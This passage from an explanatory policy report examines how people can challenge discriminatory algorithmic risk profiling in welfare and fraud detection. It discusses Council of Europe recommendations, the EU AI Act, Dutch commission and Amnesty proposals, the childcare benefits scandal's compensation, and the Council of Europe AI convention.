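Even then, the Act will require less than Mijatović did. Article 27 does not require an outside reviewer, or require an authority to abandon a system whose risks it cannot reduce. The public will be able to read a summary of the assessment in an EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, which are registered in a closed section. These are among the areas where she wanted the closest scrutiny. The Act also applies only to AI, so it may not cover a fixed scoring formula like the one used on Dutch students.

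### Calls to end risk profiling

Some critics think better assessments would not be enough. On 7 May 2026 the State Commission called on the Dutch government to stop its current data-driven profiling and limit any further spread. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described this as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. In its summary, the commission does not call the halt temporary, but says any government that wants to continue must first show that its profiling has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects.

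One of the commission's arguments shows a weakness in assessing systems one at a time. The same people may face extra checks from the tax office, the benefits agency and the police. Each system might look tolerable in its own assessment while their combined effect is severe. Mijatović touched on this in 2023, when she asked assessors to consider how a system interacts with others, but perhaps no single authority has the data to do so.

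Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. Amnesty argues that technical corrections can never fully remove bias, because the data come from an unequal society. It also argues that the choice of what to predict can discriminate even if the data are flawless. For example, a government that uses software to look for benefit fraud, but not for tax evasion by the wealthy, subjects poorer people to more suspicion. An audit comparing groups of benefit claimants would not detect this, because its data would include only claimants.

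The second argument is a stronger objection to Mijatović's approach. The first proves less than Amnesty wants it to, because an audit that reduced the minority group's false-flag rate from 10% to 5% in the example above would spare 990 innocent people from being flagged, even if some bias remained.

Critics also have to say how authorities should choose whom to check. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the State Commission's work on profiling, recommends checking a random sample or, where possible, everybody. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), he says research shows that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling, but he does not name the studies.

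That cannot be true of every system. In the invented example, the authority flags 5,750 people and finds 800 fraudsters. If it picked 5,750 people at random, it would find about 58, but the minority group's share of the innocent people checked would fall from 40% to 20%. Random checks are fairer, and how many more fraudsters they would miss depends on how well the profile works. The example assumes a system that catches 80% of fraudsters, but the State Commission complains that authorities often have no evidence of how well their profiles work.

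The case for regulated use starts from existing law, which restricts risk profiling but does not prohibit it. The Human Rights Board, the Netherlands' national human rights institution, presented a revised assessment framework in *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling* (2025). An authority first asks whether a profile distinguishes by race or nationality, directly or indirectly, and then whether the distinction can be justified. Direct distinctions by race are always unlawful. For indirect ones, the authority must meet a very strict test and do everything it can to prevent discrimination. The Board also wants legislation and binding supervision, so it does not regard the framework as sufficient.

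The Dutch standards body NEN has since published a practical guideline for profiling algorithms, which the research organisation TNO helped to write, as TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) reported in June. The draft that NEN put out for consultation in March was close to Mijatović's procedure, though the guideline is not binding. Under the draft, authorities should show that profiling is suitable and effective, talk to the people affected, test the system in practice and obtain an independent audit before deciding whether to use it.

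Its drafters disagreed about whether indirect racial distinctions can be justified. The majority accepted that an authority might in theory justify one. Amnesty and two other organisations replied that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling. Mijatović's general rule leaves the question open, because it lets an authority continue if it can meaningfully reduce the risk. If the minority is right, though, risk profiling systems that make such distinctions would each fail their assessment, and her rule would lead to the ban that Amnesty wants.

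The Dutch government has not yet decided whether to carry out the State Commission's recommendations on profiling. On 10 June 2026 the MP Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, proposed that it do so. Delta's *Commission* reported that the commission repeated its call in its final report that month. On 2 July the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that the government would respond to the profiling report and the final report together, but could not yet say when.

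## How people should be able to challenge a decision

Even a well-audited system will sometimes deny a benefit to someone who qualifies. Mijatović wanted that person to have an effective remedy, meaning a real chance to have an authority examine the violation, stop it and repair the damage. But she put prevention first, and in the 2023 Follow-up she objected to governments trying out systems on the public and dealing with the harm afterwards.

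Suppose a woman from the minority group in the earlier example applies for housing benefit. The fraud-detection system flags innocent members of this group more often than other innocent people, and it flags her. The office refuses her application in a letter that does not mention the system.

### Finding out what happened

Under the 2019 Recommendation, the office should have told the woman that it used AI. If it did not, she should still have a remedy, because Mijatović wanted states to give one to anyone who suspects that an authority secretly relied on AI, wholly or to a significant degree, for a measure against them. Otherwise the woman would have to prove that a system exists when only the office can confirm it. This rule could attract unfounded complaints, but the office can easily check whether it used a system.

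Finland, for example, already requires public bodies to publish information about their automated decision-making and to tell people when they use it in a decision, as the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis explains in *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2025), a report for the Council of Europe.

Next, the woman should be able to have a person step in and consider her side before the refusal takes effect. The 2019 Recommendation sets this as the minimum for automated decisions that significantly affect people. The timing matters because she may be unable to pay her rent if she has to wait six months to win an appeal.

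The Recommendation also requires the intervention to be "meaningful", which is harder to guarantee. An official who sees only a risk score has no basis for disagreeing with it, and even one with the full file may be too rushed to question the score, like the Estonian doctor who submitted thousands of assessments.

EU data protection law also gives people a right to human intervention, but only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Xenidis notes that public bodies and companies very widely use systems that combine software with human input. The housing office could therefore argue that the right does not apply because an employee approved the refusal.

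The woman also needs to know what counted against her. If an authority bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives that person a right to a clear explanation from the authority of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She might learn that the system had compared her income with an outdated record, which she could then correct.

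This right has several limits:

- It does not cover a fixed scoring formula that falls outside the Act's definition of AI.
- EU or national law can restrict it.
- It applies only once the authority has made a decision, while Mijatović wanted a person to intervene before the decision took effect.
- It concerns one person's case, so the office does not have to reveal how often it flags other groups.

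Because of the delay to the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the right may also be of little practical use before December 2027.

### Why discrimination is hard to prove

An explanation might show the woman that the office made a mistake, but not that it discriminated. She needs to compare her treatment with other people's to show discrimination, and the office holds the data. Xenidis says the parents in the Dutch childcare scandal struggled even to understand why the authorities had classified them as fraudsters.

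Mijatović wanted claimants to have access to the evidence they need. The 2019 Recommendation lists the data used to train and test the system, and information on how the system reached its result and how officials interpreted and acted on it. In 2023 she added that people should be able to request information about publicly used AI systems without giving a reason. A claimant could then look for a pattern before deciding whether to bring a case.

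In practice, authorities and companies often withhold information about their algorithms. French civil society organisations asked for details of the system that scores recipients of family benefits. According to Xenidis, they received partly blacked-out lists of variables and the source code of former models, but not of the current one. Mijatović was more encouraged by a 2021 ruling by Poland's Supreme Administrative Court that freedom of information law covered the algorithm that assigns cases to judges.

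Mijatović also warned courts and other bodies against the "allure of objectivity". A judge may trust a numerical score more than a claimant's account. The 2019 Recommendation says people who challenge an AI-based measure should not have to meet a higher standard of evidence than those responsible for it.

In the 2023 Follow-up, Mijatović went further and recommended that new laws on AI uphold the protections human rights law already offers, such as the reversed burden of proof in discrimination cases. Under EU equality law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the authority must prove that it did not discriminate.

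In the housing case, the woman might obtain figures showing that the system flags innocent people from her group more than two and a half times as often as other innocent people. The office would then have to justify the disparity, partly by showing that the system helps to find fraud. If the office had never measured how well the system works, it would probably lose. Without the reversal of the burden of proof, the woman would have to prove that the system was unjustified, and she would lose because those measurements didn't exist.

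This could matter a great deal in the Netherlands, given the State Commission's complaint about unproven profiles.

One participant in Mijatović's March 2023 meeting with national human rights structures wanted whoever uses the algorithm to bear the burden of proof in every case of alleged discrimination. Mijatović's recommendation refers to the existing safeguard, so she probably still expected claimants to present some initial evidence.

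That evidence can still be difficult to obtain, especially if the office does not record ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice eased the problem somewhat in *Meister* (2012), a job applicant's case, by holding that a refusal to disclose information can help to establish a presumption of discrimination. In 2020, a court in Bologna criticised a food-delivery company for not disclosing how its algorithm ranked riders, but found indirect discrimination even without that information.

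EU law also protects some groups better than others. Its rules on racial discrimination cover social security, but its rules on disability and age cover only employment. A disabled person who loses a benefit may therefore have to rely on national law for the reversed burden of proof. Reversing the burden would do little for the man with back pain in the Estonian example unless missing records affected a protected group more than others. He mainly needs somebody to examine him or correct his file.

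### An independent authority that can stop the system

Most people who lose a benefit cannot afford to analyse an algorithm. Mijatović therefore wanted them to be able to complain to an independent authority with expertise in both technology and human rights. She wanted this authority to be able to investigate public bodies and companies on its own initiative, with full access to relevant information, including datasets and source code. She complained that trade secrets still limited this access.

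Mijatović did not think data protection authorities could do this alone. They have strong mandates and can impose fines, but she wrote that they "will rarely have the comprehensive human rights knowledge" and technical expertise needed to address wider violations. Relying on them had also made policymakers concentrate on privacy. Some AI systems harm people without processing personal data, so data protection law does not cover those systems.

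The Dutch fines show that a data protection authority can act against a discriminatory algorithm when personal data are involved, but fining the Tax Administration does not repay the parents.

Mijatović left states free to create a new authority, as Spain was then doing with a separate AI agency, or to expand an existing one. Either way, the authority had to work closely with national human rights structures and have enough money. Estonia's equality body, for example, can do little because it is underfunded.

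The authority should be able to suspend a system once it has established a violation. In her 2023 conclusions, Mijatović also asked for courts, regulators and human rights structures to have the power to:

- impose a moratorium on further use of a system;
- delete datasets;
- destroy systems that result from unlawful data processing.

These powers matter because the woman could win her case while the office kept using the same system on everyone else. However, deleting the dataset may destroy evidence that other victims need, so an authority would have to preserve a secure copy for their claims before ordering the office to erase its data.

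Mijatović also asked states to consider collective redress, which lets many people bring one case together. In the example above, the system wrongly flags 1,980 people from the minority group. Few of them would sue alone over a benefit decision, but together they could share the cost of an expert. They could also compare their files and find a pattern that isn't visible in a single file.

She thought the small number of cases so far suggested "significant underreporting". That is plausible, since people cannot complain about a system they do not know exists, but the number of cases alone cannot show how much harm goes unreported.

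### Compensation for the Dutch parents

Mijatović wanted reparation to be "prompt and adequate", and noted in 2023 that the AI cases she reviewed had taken several years to reach even a first decision. Compensation was also slow in the Dutch childcare scandal, which became public in 2018. The government did not decide to compensate victims until 2020. Parents who sought more than the standard €30,000 had to request an individual assessment, and many waited years for the result.

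The government first expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people eventually received €30,000 or more. That could be adequate for a family with a modest debt, but it may not be for the parents who had divorced or lost custody of their children.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people who received compensation were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation would total at least €600 million. NRC relied on seven sources close to the process and on internal emails and memos.

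The dispute concerns "stop letters", which told parents that their payments would end and gave them a chance to respond. The government treated parents as victims if the Tax Administration had stopped their benefits without such a letter. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received one. According to NRC's sources, the responsible ministers blocked use of the letter records because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The Government Audit Service concluded in 2026 that the records were accurate.

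The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the findings. It said many people had assumed the records were incomplete, so the government had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. It also said nobody could tell how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

The reports do not show that there were few victims. If exactly 20,000 payments were wrong, 24,000 people would still have been entitled to compensation, far more than the government first expected.

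They also do not show that reversing the burden of proof leads to mistaken payments, because a reversed burden still lets an authority defend itself with evidence. According to NRC's sources, the government had evidence in this case and chose not to use it. A quick initial payment followed by a check of the records might have helped families while paying fewer people who were not entitled to the money.

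### Human review in the AI convention

In the final stage of the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI convention, Mijatović asked for an explicit right to an effective remedy, "including the right to human review of automated decisions". She linked this to Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which already guarantees an effective remedy.

The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024 does not include a right to human review. Some of her other requests fared better:

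| What Mijatović requested | What the convention provides |
|---|---|
| An effective remedy | States must ensure accessible and effective remedies, as far as their international obligations require them |
| Human review of automated decisions | "Effective procedural guarantees", without naming human review |
| Protection from violations by public bodies and companies | Coverage of public bodies, except in national defence and, if a state chooses, national security; each state also chooses how to address risks from companies |
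| Clear criteria for banning unacceptable uses | Each state assesses whether it needs a ban or moratorium |

The convention also requires independent oversight and a way for people to complain. They must receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or "substantially informed".

The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives human review as an example of what effective safeguards should include. That could help the woman's lawyer argue for a review, but the report does not create a separate right to one. It also lets states define "substantially informed", so a government could decide that the term does not cover a risk score that only prompted an official to look at her file.

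For now, she could not rely on the convention, because it is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, according to the legal journal eucrim. The EU is not a member state, so at least three members still have to ratify.

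Estonia and the Netherlands have not signed the convention individually. But when the EU ratified it, the EU declared that the convention would apply wherever the EU treaties do, for matters within the EU's powers.

### The new Commissioner's speech on digital welfare

*Protecting human rights in the digitalisation of social welfare systems* is a speech that Michael O'Flaherty, Mijatović's successor as Commissioner, gave in Chișinău, Moldova, on 18 March 2026. He said the convention had been "neglected" and urged governments to ratify it. The EU ratified it in the same city two months later.

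He repeated Mijatović's demands that humans remain in charge, that authorities assess algorithms for human rights risks, and that national human rights institutions have a central role. Like her, he warned that people cannot easily seek a remedy if they do not know how or where an error occurred.

O'Flaherty was more welcoming towards the technology than Mijatović had been in her 2021 speech. He supported digitalising welfare and said it could help authorities find people who do not claim benefits they are entitled to, but he also cited the Dutch childcare scandal as an example of the risks.

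O'Flaherty's main addition was a warning about "automation bias", the tendency of people who supervise a system to trust it over their own judgement. Mijatović had described officials accepting results without question, but O'Flaherty asked for training to prevent it. He overstated the problem when he said that a person who disagrees with a machine "will opt for the machine assessment", since the American social workers in Grimon and Mills' trial did not simply follow the score. Still, his warning strengthens the case for more than a formal right to human review, because the woman would gain little if the reviewer trusted the score as much as the first official did.

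In the speech, O’Flaherty asked EU governments to defend the AI Act against a "so-called simplification exercise" that he feared would weaken it. The Digital Omnibus came into force four months later. He did not repeat Mijatović's calls for collective redress, a reversed burden of proof or the deletion of datasets in the speech.
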